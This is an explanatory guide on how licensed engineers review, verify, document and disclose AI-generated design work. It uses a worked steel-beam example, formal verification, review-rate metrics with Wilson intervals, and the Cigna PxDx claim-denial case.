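US engineers may also design steel by a method that leaves the loads unfactored and lowers the permitted strength instead. Under that method, 200 kNm would be the right moment. The AI mixed the two methods. A reviewer can see this only if she knows which method the project uses.

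### One review from start to finish

The engineer begins with the brief. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Guide to the Standard for Documented Checks of Engineering and Geoscience Work* (2023) separates input requirements, such as the client's objectives and the applicable codes, from input data, such as surveys and design assumptions. She has to check both. For the beam, she takes the span from the architect's current drawing, the dead load from the layers of the floor, and the imposed load from the use of the room. She uses the original documents because an AI system's summary of them may already contain the mistake she is looking for.

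Suppose the brief describes an office, but the client has since decided to store files there. The imposed load should now be 30 kN/m, which raises the factored load to 60 kN/m and the moment to 480 kNm. An engineer who recalculates everything from the old brief will get 288 kNm, correct the AI's beam and believe she has done her job. A beam with a design strength of exactly 288 kNm has a nominal strength of 320 kNm, and full shelves would produce a moment of (10 + 30) × 8 = 320 kNm, leaving no margin. Recalculation can't reveal this error because the engineer and the AI started from the same wrong number, so she has to ask the client what the room is for.

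The regulator's guide distinguishes verification, which confirms that finished work satisfies its input requirements, from validation, which confirms that it can serve its intended purpose. The 288 kNm beam passes verification against the old brief but fails validation.

Before she opens the AI's calculation, the engineer writes down roughly what she expects. For the office, the loads total 25 kN/m, the factors will raise that by a bit under half, and L²/8 is 8, so the moment should be between 270 and 310 kNm. When she then reads 200, she has to explain the difference. If she had read 200 first, she might have noticed that 25 × 8 gives the same figure and moved on. She can do this for larger structures too, even if she can only predict a proportion. On a regular grid of columns, a corner column should carry about a quarter of the floor load of an interior one.

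Next she checks the assumptions and code clauses against their sources. The Legal 500 describes an architect's code study that cites a provision on the fire resistance of a building's frame. The provision does not exist in the applicable edition, because a language model has combined the base code with another jurisdiction's amendment. Nobody traces the citation because nobody has been assigned to, and the architect seals the set. To catch this error, someone has to open the adopted code and its local amendments, find the clause and read enough of it to tell whether it covers this building.

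The AI's beam calculation omits the load factors but contains no false citations, so checking its citations would not reveal the error. The reviewing engineer also has to list what the code requires for a floor beam and look for each item in the output.

Then she recalculates by another method. She can find the force at each support, 36 × 8 ÷ 2 = 144 kN, and take the area under the shear diagram from the support to midspan, ½ × 144 × 4 = 288 kNm. This method is an alternative to the formula, but it catches an error in the load only if she worked out the 36 kN/m herself. Starting from the AI's 25 kN/m, it gives 100 kN at the support and 200 kNm at midspan, and appears to confirm the mistake. The same happens if she loads the AI's input file into a conventional analysis program.

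Asking a second AI system to check the first takes little effort and can find errors, but it isn't an independent check in the same sense. The two may share faults, and a second system given the same brief will also design for an office. It probably helps to tell the second system exactly what the design must satisfy. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a test by the AI company Anthropic in which its Claude model searched for 21 known errors in software. Using an informal proof of correctness, the model found 8 errors when it had to infer the rule that the code should obey, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. Supplying the rule also raised the number it found by ordinary code review from 11 to 20. The gain may not be the same for beams, but a request to check a beam against specific load combinations is likely to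 work better than a general request to check it.

She also looks for what is missing. The AI calculated bending but did not check shear at the supports, how far the beam sags, whether the floor stops it from buckling sideways, or the connections. A checklist helps if she writes it before reading the output, because a tidy calculation can look complete even when it omits necessary checks. The British Columbian regulator warns that a checklist must never replace the checker's judgment. A standard list would not include changes specific to the project, such as the client moving the filing cabinets.

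She can use a sensitivity test to decide which inputs to check again. Starting from a moment of 288 kNm, she raises each input by 10 per cent in turn. The moment rises by 3 per cent for the dead load, 7 per cent for the imposed load and 21 per cent for the span. An error of a few centimetres in the thickness of the floor finish will therefore matter little. If she has time for only two phone calls, she should use them to confirm the span and the use of the room, which determines the imposed load.

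Finally, she accepts, changes or rejects the output. Changing 200 to 288 or 480 would correct the calculation for this beam, but an AI system that left out the load factors here has probably left them out elsewhere. Unless she can show that the error is confined to one beam, she should reject the whole set of calculations. Whoever revises them must also follow the new loads down into the columns and footings, and someone must check the revision. She should hold the design until the client has confirmed what the room is for.

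### Whether her check counts as a check by someone else

If an engineer directs an AI system to design a beam and takes responsibility for the beam, the design is her work, and her review of it is arguably a self-check rather than an independent check.

British Columbia's regulator, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, tells engineers in its guide not to rely on self-checking alone if the work is complex, uses innovative methods or includes a structural design that needs independent review, or if the likelihood or consequences of an error are unacceptable. The guide dates from before most engineers used AI and does not settle whether an AI-generated design is an innovative method. A cautious engineer would treat it as one until her firm has some experience with the tool. The regulator suggests that a sole practitioner, who has no colleague to ask, return to the work later and check it with a different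 means of analysis, after considering whether other prudent engineers would think that enough.

The regulator also says that lack of time or budget does not justify skipping a check, and that an engineer may not check less because she expects the client or the building department to review the work afterwards. The fee therefore has to include checking from the start, because AI makes the design itself look almost free.

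The size of an output also affects how much work it takes to check. The American Council of Engineering Companies suggests in its *Guidelines on the Use of AI by Design Professional Firms* (2024) that firms keep AI outputs small and simple enough for employees to understand and review thoroughly. An engineer can ask for one floor at a time, with the loads and the code clauses on the first page.

### Established forms of design verification

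Nuclear engineers have had to verify designs formally for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires measures to check that a design is adequate, such as a design review, an alternative or simplified calculation, or a testing programme. People other than the original designers must do the checking, although they may work for the same organisation. The rule was still in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the federal text, *Appendix B to Part 50*.

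Each form has different strengths. In a design review, experienced engineers question the concept, the assumptions and the choice of method. They may well ask what the room is for, but they can fail to notice that a load factor is missing. An alternative calculation is very likely to find the missing factor but, as the beam example shows, will not find a wrong brief. A test shows how the real thing behaves. If a contractor loaded the AI's beam to 36 kN/m, it would start to fail, because the resulting bending moment of 288 kNm is well above its nominal strength of 222 kNm. But passing a test at 36 kN/m would only show that a beam is strong enough for an office floor. Testing matters more for AI-written control software than for a beam, because engineers have no simple formula that predicts what a program will do.

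The rule calls for "individuals or groups" to do the check, so an AI system probably cannot be the only checker. An engineer can still use AI to prepare the alternative calculation if she works through it and takes responsibility for the check.

Bridge engineers in the UK deal with the wrong-brief problem more directly. British highway authorities approve bridges under the Design Manual for Roads and Bridges' *Technical approval of highway structures*. As Essex Highways (2021) describes it, the authority and the designer start with an "Approval in Principle", which fixes the bridge's form, principal details, traffic loads, technical standards and category of check. The authority then has to accept a design certificate and a check certificate, which it sometimes combines. For bridges in categories 2 and 3, a checking office signs its own form. On East Lothian Council's *Technical Approval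 of Highway Structures*, the checkers certify that they used reasonable professional skill and care in their work, but they do not guarantee the bridge.

If warehouses and offices went through the same process, someone outside the design team would have to agree to "office, 15 kN/m" before the AI calculated anything. That would give the client an obvious opportunity to mention the files. However, the designer and the checker both work from the approved document, so an error that gets past the first stage will probably get past the others. An ordinary building firm could adapt the process by having the client sign a one-page statement of loads, codes and room uses before the AI run and confirm it again before construction.

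### When a computer-checked proof can replace reading

For some software, engineers may soon have a better option than reading AI output. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) says he would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions. If the AI invents a step, the checker rejects the proof and the AI must try again, so the AI's unreliability hardly matters.

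Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude started with existing tests, which try a library on a great many inputs, and turned them into precise statements about how the library should behave on all the inputs they cover. It then proved that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash under specified conditions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian. A typical proof ran to about 600,000 lines, but nobody needs to read them because a separate program, Rocq, checked them.

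The work also found errors that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so a human reviewer would probably have missed it.

An engineer can reasonably let such a proof replace reading the code, but only for the property it covers, and only after someone competent has read its assumptions and conclusions. The proofs in Anthropic's project cover single-threaded programs for one family of processors, running in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. They do not show that the libraries do everything their users want. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties they have verified. Engineers would do well to do the same in their reports.

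A water utility might use a proof to check the conventional controller that limits its AI-run pumps. The specification could state that the controller never changes a pump's speed by more than 5 per cent a minute, whatever its sensor readings. A proof can cover every sequence of readings, while testing can try only some. The proof cannot establish that 5 per cent a minute is gentle enough for a sixty-year-old main, so an engineer has to decide that from the condition of the pipe.

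*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes two ways a proof can go wrong that a proof checker cannot detect. One is that the proof may be about a model of the program that doesn't match the program. If an AI system reads the controller's code and rewrites it in a proof language, it may leave out what happens when a sensor fails, and the proof will then not apply to the installed controller. In one benchmark the paper cites, AI-written models scored near 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for matching the real code. Anthropic and Theorem avoided part of this problem by working on the compiled program that the processor runs.

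The other is that the specification may not express what people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a paper on translating mathematics into a proof language. Researchers gave an AI system the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies 5 by 9. In its translation, the system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, including the false statement.

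An engineer could also prove correctly that, for every imposed load up to 15 kN/m, the factored moment does not exceed the design strength of the 288 kNm beam. That proof would not show that the beam is safe if the room is filled with files that impose a heavier load.

Checking that an AI output answers the right question is easier in mathematics than in engineering. When AI agents working for Anthropic proved Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer could check, another program confirmed that the statement they had proved matched the one in a standard mathematical library. No library records what a particular client needs from a building, so someone has to write it down first. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a piece of software.

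So the engineer puts her effort into the specification instead of the code, and the specification is usually much shorter. She can test it as well as read it. She should find at least one realistic case that satisfies all the assumptions, a check that would have exposed the trick with x. She should also try a design she knows is bad, such as a pump controller that once burst a main. If the specification accepts that design, it needs another clause.

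### What to record

In British Columbia, a bylaw requires engineers to document a check of all professional work they issue to others. This includes software outputs and messages that contain a professional recommendation, so an AI-drafted email advising a contractor to go ahead needs a check too. The record must show who made the check, the date, what they checked, and any issues and corrections. For AI, Engineers and Geoscientists BC advises that engineers may also need to note the make and version of the tool, run a range of test cases, and keep the inputs and outputs. In Newfoundland and Labrador, PEGNL expects a record of AI's role in the work and of the sources behind it.

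A record that meets all of these can still fit on one page. For the beam, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Work and responsible engineer | Second-floor beam B12; name and licence number |
| Tool and version | Product, model version and date of the run |
| Inputs | Full prompt, architect's drawing revision C, loads from the brief of 3 March |
| Output as received | Saved calculation file; design moment 200 kNm |
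| Expected answer | 270–310 kNm, written at 9:10, before opening the output |
| Checks made | Inputs against originals; load factors against the adopted code; moment from support forces; list of missing checks; each input raised by 10 per cent |
| Problems found | No load factors; client confirmed by phone that the room will store files |
| Changes | Imposed load 30 kN/m; design moment 480 kNm; all 40 floor beams recalculated |
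| Decision | First version rejected 14 May; revised version accepted 16 May |
| Reviewer and time | Name; 14 May, 9:05–9:50, and 16 May, 14:00–15:30 |

Neither regulator asks for start and end times, but they take almost no effort to record. The expected answer is also worth an extra line, since it shows that the engineer had her own view before she saw the AI's.

The record of a check should contain enough detail for another engineer to repeat it. For example, the entry could read "Support force 144 kN, moment 288 kNm, office loading" rather than "Reviewed, OK". A colleague could then notice years later that the check assumed office use. According to the British Columbian regulator, good records also let an engineer who takes over a project at short notice see what others have already checked.

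Engineers in British Columbia must keep project records for at least ten years after the project ends. If a document stays in use, the ten years start when people stop using it. If a utility relies on a pipe-scoring model until 2035, engineers must keep the records until at least 2045. By then the supplier will almost certainly have withdrawn the version of the AI product the firm used, and the chat history may have disappeared with the employee's account. The firm should save prompts and outputs in its own project files, in a format that opens without the AI product.

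A good record is only evidence of a check. The Legal 500 warns that following a documented method gives no safe harbour from liability. It adds that a missing record does not prove that nobody reviewed the work, but without one the firm has to rely on people's memories. PEGNL's complaints committee would consider evidence of the verification steps and professional oversight when deciding whether an engineer met the standard, so an engineer before the committee who checked carefully but kept no record would find it much harder to defend herself.

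### Telling the client about AI

Regulators and professional bodies disagree about whether an engineer must tell her client that she used AI. In Case 24-2, NSPE's ethics board found no general duty to do so unless the contract requires it. PEGNL requires engineers to disclose their use of AI to clients, regulators or stakeholders where AI "materially influences a deliverable". Engineers and Geoscientists BC has no explicit disclosure rule but asks engineers to consider sharing the risks of AI with the client. ACEC says only that firms "may wish to consider" whether they must disclose, and adds that its guidelines do not set a standard of care.

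The case against a general duty to disclose AI use is that the client is paying for the engineer's judgment and has her seal as assurance. Engineers don't usually announce which analysis program they used. Suppliers are also building AI into so many ordinary products that the client would soon learn nothing from a notice on every drawing, and a badly worded notice could look like an attempt to shift blame.

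But an AI system, unlike an analysis program, may choose the structure. A client who knows the firm uses AI can ask for a second engineer's review, refuse to let the firm upload confidential plans, or question a fee based on six weeks of drafting when the work took one night. These are the client's decisions, and the client can't make them without being told. PEGNL has the stronger argument where AI has made engineering choices, but its case is weaker where AI has only tidied the wording of a report.

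The word "materially" will be hard to apply. If AI sized a beam but the engineer then designed it herself from the code and used her own figure, the AI arguably had no material influence on it. If she kept the AI's beam layout and corrected only the sizes, the AI did have a material influence. Under PEGNL's second, broader trigger, engineers must inform clients when AI influences a project's outcomes, timelines or costs, and must ensure informed consent. A firm that promises drawings in two weeks instead of six because of AI would have to tell the client, even if every beam came out the same size. Consent also has to come before the work, so disclosing the AI use only in the final report would be too late.

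The disagreement matters less in practice because most useful engineering prompts contain private material, such as a site plan or borehole logs. An engineer who asks permission to upload it, as the ethics board expects, has already told the client about the AI. Disclosure also satisfies both NSPE and PEGNL, and it avoids the risk of breaching a contract or bid condition that the engineer hasn't read closely. ACEC warns that firms may not know that software they already own contains AI, so it is risky to promise a client that they use none.

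A short paragraph in the proposal is enough for most projects:

> We use AI to prepare draft calculations and layouts. A licensed engineer directs this work, checks it independently and takes responsibility for it. We will ask for your written permission before we enter your confidential information into an AI service. Please tell us before we start if you do not want us to use AI on your project.

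The last sentence gives the client a real choice only if the firm can still do the job without AI, so the firm should work out the fee and schedule for that option before sending the proposal.

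## Measuring how often review happens

A firm that records every check can calculate its review rate by dividing the number of AI-assisted decisions that a person reviewed by the total number of AI-assisted decisions. The firm chooses how to count both numbers, so it can change the rate by tens of percentage points without doing any more reviews.

### Four counting rules

The firm has to define what counts as one decision. Suppose an AI system sizes 40 floor beams and an engineer checks one of them. Her review rate is 100 per cent if the whole set of calculations counts as one decision, but 2.5 per cent if each beam does. A sensible unit is the smallest output that a reviewer could reject while accepting the rest, which here is a beam. This unit does not work for a pump that AI adjusts every ten seconds, because nobody reviews the adjustments one by one. In that case, the firm should count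 each set of approved limits for the pump as a decision and report the automatic adjustments separately.

Any measure of how often review happens also has to account for AI use that nobody logged. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), from a company that sells code-checking tools, found that 35 per cent of software developers reached their AI tools through personal accounts, which an employer's log would probably miss. An engineering firm can estimate how much its own log misses by picking finished projects at random and asking staff which parts they produced with AI. If 8 of 40 those parts are missing from the log, the log probably holds only about 80 per cent of the firm's AI-assisted decisions.

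A reasonable minimum for counting a review is that a named person accepted, changed or rejected the output and noted what she compared it with. Opening a file should not count. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted contributions to open-source projects, separately counted contributions whose only feedback came from AI bots or from the person who had submitted them. An engineering firm could similarly list an engineer's checks of her own AI-assisted work separately from checks by a colleague.

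The last rule is that the firm should compare the time of review with the time when somebody outside the design team first relied on the output, or when the equipment first changed. Suppose an engineer approves a steel frame on Thursday, but the contractor ordered the steel from Tuesday's draft. The firm's records will show a review before the formal issue date, although the decision took effect two days before the review.

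### A firm with 1,200 decisions

Suppose a firm logs 1,200 AI-assisted decisions in a year and applies these rules one after another:

| What the firm counts | Decisions | Share of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Any logged review | 1,080 | 90% |
| Review before the decision took effect | 960 | 80% |
| Review before effect, by an engineer competent in the field | 900 | 75% |
| The same, with evidence of a check (estimated from an audit) | 810 | 67.5% |

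The firm could publish any of the first three figures without falsifying a record. The second row excludes 120 reviews that came too late. The third excludes another 60 done by people working outside their field, such as an electrical engineer who approved a foundation.

The fourth row needs an audit, because the other three rely on the reviewers' own entries. An auditor who did none of the reviews picks 60 of the 900 at random and asks for evidence, such as a hand calculation or a marked-up drawing. For 6 of the 60, she finds only the approval. If 10 per cent of all 900 reviews also lack evidence, that leaves 810 reviews, or 67.5 per cent of 1,200.

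Another sample of 60 might have turned up 3 such records, or 10. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show this uncertainty. If p is the share found in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, then:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.1 and n = 60, the centre is 12.4 per cent and the half-width is 7.7 points. The share of the 900 reviews that lack evidence is therefore between about 5 and 20 per cent, and the firm's review rate is between about 60 per cent (75 × 0.80) and 72 per cent (75 × 0.95, using the unrounded value). The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 2 to 18 per cent. But it fails when an audit finds no problems, because it gives a range of zero to zero, as if 60 clean records proved that the other 840 were clean. For the same result, the Wilson interval is zero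 to 6 per cent.

A larger audit narrows the range slowly. If the auditor checked 240 records and found 24 without evidence, the review rate would lie between about 64 and 70 per cent. She would have done four times the work to halve the uncertainty. For most firms, checking 60 records is enough to tell whether a published rate is credible, and in this example the published 90 per cent is not.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the log holds just 80 per cent of the firm's AI-assisted decisions, the true total is 1,500, and the 810 reviews are 54 per cent of it. The estimate may also be too low, because reviewers may have checked some of the 120 decisions with no logged review carefully without recording it. The auditor can ask about a sample of those decisions, though a firm would be unwise to claim a review that it cannot show.

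### Weighting by consequence

All 1,200 decisions count equally in the figures so far, whether an error would delay a drawing or kill someone. Suppose the 900 timely reviews by competent engineers divide like this:

| Worst plausible result of an error | Decisions | Reviews | Review rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rework or delay | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Serious damage | 150 | 80 | 53% |
| Death | 50 | 20 | 40% |

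The overall rate is still 75 per cent, but the firm is reviewing the wrong things. It could weight the three rows by 1, 10 and 100, which gives (800 + 800 + 2,000) ÷ (1,000 + 1,500 + 5,000), or 48 per cent. Weights of 1, 5 and 20 give 58 per cent. Nobody can say which weights are right, and a firm could choose the ones that give it a better figure. Publishing the three rates separately is more honest. For the last row, the firm also needs a list of the 30 decisions that nobody reviewed properly, because an engineer should look at each of them now.

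The audit should also take consequences into account. A random sample of 60 from the 900 reviews would include, on average, only one or two of the 20 in the bottom row, so the auditor should check all 20 and sample the rest.

Large projects can distort the rate in a similar way. Suppose one project has 1,000 of the decisions and 980 logged reviews, while ten small projects together have the other 200 decisions and 100 logged reviews. The pooled rate is the 90 per cent in the first table, but the average project's rate is 54 per cent. For this reason *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which compares the review of AI-written and human-written code, summarises each software project before combining them. A client with a small project would want the average project's rate.

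### Override rate

The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changed or rejected. If the firm's engineers changed or rejected 27 of the 900, the rate is 3 per cent. That could happen if 3 per cent of the outputs contained errors and the engineers found them all. It could also happen if 30 per cent contained errors and the engineers found one in ten, in which case 243 faulty outputs would have gone out with an engineer's approval. To tell these cases apart, the firm also needs to know the detection rate, which is the share of errors that reviewers find.

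A high rate of changes is ambiguous too, because the AI's output may be poor or the reviewers may only be rewording sentences. The firm should count changes to engineering content separately from changes to wording.

Comparing how often engineers change the AI's outputs, between reviewers and over time, is more useful than looking at a single rate. Suppose five engineers review randomly assigned outputs from the same system. Four of them change about 8 per cent, and the fifth changes none of her 150. If she were as demanding as the others, the chance of that would be about four in a million (0.92¹⁵⁰), so somebody should go through a few of her reviews with her. A sudden fall in everyone's rate after a software update is also worth investigating, because the new version may be better or its mistakes may be harder to see.

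Published figures from software are much higher than 3 per cent. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 68 per cent of the AI-agent contributions that only humans had reviewed, which leaves about 32 per cent unmerged. They merged 45 per cent of those that only AI tools had reviewed. Merge rates are a loose guide to overrides, since people abandon some contributions for unrelated reasons and change others before merging them. Still, an engineering firm that reports 3 per cent for its own AI drafts should be able to explain why they need so much less correction.

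Managers can also set the override rate in advance. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* describes internal documents from the insurer UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, whose algorithm predicts how long patients will need rehabilitation. For 2023, the company reportedly set staff a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and those who missed it risked discipline. A low override rate under such a target cannot be used to judge the algorithm.

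The lawsuit against UnitedHealth also shows that the same decisions can produce very different rates. The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, and that they won about 90 per cent of their appeals. On those figures, appeals overturned about 0.18 per cent of all denials. Neither the 90 per cent nor the 0.18 per cent is the algorithm's error rate, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. An engineering firm likewise can't work out its error rate by counting only the errors its clients report, and clients are less likely to notice an undersized beam than patients are to notice a refused claim.

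### Time per review

A very short review time can show that a review did not happen, since nobody can check a 20-page calculation in 40 seconds. Review time is much weaker evidence that a review did happen, because a file can stay open on a screen while the engineer is on the phone.

The firm should report the median and the shortest times, because one long entry can raise the mean enough to hide many short ones. An engineer who approves nine outputs in ten seconds each, and leaves the tenth open for an hour over lunch, has a mean review time of just over six minutes but a median of ten seconds.

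Timesheets give a rough cross-check. If a proper check of the firm's typical output takes 45 minutes, 900 checks take 675 hours. If the reviewers recorded only 200 hours of checking, they had time for about 267 proper checks, and the other 633 reviews were less thorough than that.

The time between submission and merger is a poor measure of how much checking a contribution receives, because much of that time can be spent waiting. In every month that *3100 Opinions* covers, the median AI-agent contribution was merged faster than the median human one. Yet *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a study of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, who found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

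### The Cigna denials

Health insurance provides the best-known case of a 100% review rate with reportedly very little review. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used a system called PxDx to check the procedure on each claim against the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. The system flagged mismatches, and Cigna's doctors signed off the refusals.

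In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed. Former employees described approving refusals in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that approving 50 took ten seconds.

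A doctor signed off each of these refusals, so by the simplest measure the review rate was 100 per cent. An outsider would not have learned much from the override rate either, because a low rate could have meant that the list was accurate. The time spent on each review was what caused alarm.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and in court it has called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company argues in the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that its doctors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies drawn from the medical literature, and that they looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the policy and other basic information on the claim.

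This defence is partly reasonable, because confirming that a code is missing from a list takes very little time. But a computer can do that without a doctor, so a doctor adds something only if she considers what the list leaves out. ProPublica describes a patient whose doctor ordered a $350 vitamin D test for bone pain. Cigna refused to pay because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test itself found a deficiency. An outside reviewer who read his medical record reversed the refusal seven months after the test. Like a doctor who only confirms the mismatch, an engineer who approves a beam because the program's results column is green adds nothing to the computer's check.

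Patients suing Cigna in California say state law requires licensed doctors, not computers, to decide what is medically necessary. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but let three of the six plaintiffs continue with a claim that Cigna breached its duty to plan members. Two of those three can also continue with a claim under the state's unfair competition law. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to certify a class of 3 million people. Under the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna responds in January 2027 and the plaintiffs reply in March. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027, so a ruling on whether the doctors' reviews were adequate is unlikely before the middle of 2027. A similar case is under way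 in Connecticut.

Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards that showed how fast they cleared PxDx cases. For other work it gave each task a "handle time", according to a later article by the same two news organisations (republished by PNHP, a US doctors' group). Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, while others told the reporters it was the most time doctors should spend. An engineering firm that records review times should keep them for audits and not rank its engineers by speed. It should also remove any button that approves 50 outputs at once, at least for decisions that need individual review.

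### What people report about checking AI

Several surveys since 2025 have asked people how much AI output they check. Besides Sonar's, they include McKinsey's *The state of AI*, which covers firms, and Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026). *Alignment Debt* (2025) and *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) survey AI users more generally.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Question | Result |
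|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | People at firms that use generative AI; 2025 report | How much AI content do employees review before use? | 27% said all of it; a similar share said 20% or less |
| Sonar | 1,149 software developers, October 2025 | Do you agree that "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it"? | 48% completely agreed; 27% somewhat agreed |
| *Alignment Debt* | About 410 AI users; published November 2025 | Do you cross-check AI outputs against outside sources? | 84.6% said yes |
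| Omni Calculator | 347 AI users among 403 US engineers and engineering students, January–February 2026 | Do you trust AI results? | 88.8% said only with verification |
| *When Should I Trust This?* | About 1,000 chatbot users; published October 2026 | How often do you verify answers? | 14 people said always; 39 said never |

Much of the spread comes from how the question is worded. Asking whether people check gets about 85 per cent, while asking whether they always check can get about 1 per cent, because nearly everybody checks sometimes but hardly anybody does every time. Even if 48 per cent of developers really do always check, that would not mean that 48 per cent of AI-assisted code is checked, because heavy users may check less. It is also unclear what a developer means by "somewhat" agreeing that she "always" checks.

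The Omni Calculator survey is the closest to engineering, but it needs the most careful reading. Its respondents described themselves as engineers or students. Although their answers were about trust, the company, which runs online calculators, summarises them as 89 per cent who "verify every result". A question about methods is more informative. Buntz (2026), in *How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI*, reports that 52.4 per cent of the AI users do a rough hand calculation, 29.4 per cent consult a manual or textbook, and 13.8 per cent trust the result if the steps look correct. The last group would probably have accepted 200 kilonewton-metres for the undersized beam, because the steps in that calculation all looked correct.

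Other surveys found much lower rates of checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 per cent of employees relied on AI output without checking it, and an EY survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI content.

*The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's newer survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), polled 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about practices that included deciding how and when AI outputs need human validation. Firms that gained most from AI were more likely to have made that decision. But a firm can have a good policy on when to review and still review little, so the 2025 figure remains more useful for estimating a review rate.

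### What logs show

People usually check less thoroughly than they say they do. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), researchers watched people use AI chatbots. The participants hovered over or clicked on the cited sources less than 25 per cent of the time on every platform, and with ChatGPT they clicked about 12 per cent of the time. They were still satisfied with the answers. Some may have checked in other ways, and people probably take less care in a study than they would with a foundation report.

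Software projects have the best logs, because their platforms record every comment on a proposed change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 changes that AI agents proposed to popular open-source projects. AI agents alone reviewed 7,625 of them, humans alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034. So 39 per cent of the changes had some recorded review, and 16 per cent had a recorded review by a human. Leaving out the changes with no recorded review would make human review look more common, at 41 per cent.

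Sonar's 48 per cent and this 16 per cent describe different people, and Sonar asked about checks before a developer commits code, which leave no trace on the platform. Maintainers can also read a change and merge it without comment. The gap therefore doesn't establish that developers exaggerate, but it does show why a regulator shouldn't accept a survey of a firm's staff in place of its logs. *3100 Opinions* gives some grounds for optimism, since the share of AI-agent changes without any review fell steadily over the period it covers, though it stayed higher than the share for human-written changes.

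Review logs also miss the work of directing the AI, which matters a great deal to a licensed engineer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that Duma and colleagues found humans involved with AI-written changes were often steering the agent rather than independently reviewing its code. In engineering, steering may be the better evidence of responsible charge. An engineer who directed a foundation design from the start might log one review or none, and an engineer who only checked the finished package would also log one review. A firm that wants to show responsible charge should therefore separately count the decisions for which an engineer set the criteria before the AI began. The 67.5 per cent in the example above would not show how many of those engineers could properly seal the work.

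### Licensed engineers

No published survey appears to measure how much AI output licensed engineers check. The engineering societies have mostly asked about expectations. In a 2025 NSPE survey, 92 per cent of engineers agreed that AI will play a significant role in the profession. In a poll at an NCSEA town hall with about 750 participants, about 65 per cent of attendees expected AI to transform structural engineering significantly. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) draws on 21 interviews with firm leaders, clients, insurers, licensing officials and others. The participants stressed independent verification, but the study was not designed to measure how common any view or practice is.

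Surveyors have come slightly closer than engineers to measuring how often review happens. Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026) asked 3,148 people in construction and commercial property how closely their organisations follow the surveyors' AI standard, which requires random checks of high-volume output. Only 14 per cent in construction and 22 per cent in property reported strong or full alignment. The survey covered adherence to the whole standard, so it doesn't give a rate of review.

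A licensing board could fill the gap at little expense by asking engineers, when they renew their licences, about the last ten AI-assisted calculations they issued. Each engineer would report how many she had checked by another method before issuing them, and for how many she had set the criteria before the AI started. The board would learn more from these counts than from asking whether she verifies AI outputs, since nearly everyone would say yes. It could then ask a few dozen engineers, chosen at random, for the records.

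## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

The firm with 1,200 AI-assisted decisions could raise its review rate to 100 per cent and still issue most of the errors the AI made, because a review helps only if the reviewer finds the error. How many errors get through depends on four numbers:

errors remaining = N × p × (1 − c × d)

N is the number of AI outputs, p is the share that contain an error, c is the review rate, and d is the detection rate among the reviewed outputs.

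Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 40 of which contain an error. If engineers review every output and find 60 per cent of the errors, 16 remain. If they review only half of the outputs but find 90 per cent of the errors in that half, 22 remain. A regulator who saw only the two review rates would expect a much larger difference in the number of errors left.

The formula assumes that the engineers choose which half to review at random. If they instead choose the half where errors are most likely, and it contains 30 of the 40 errors, they find 27 and only 13 remain. They then do better than the engineers who reviewed everything.

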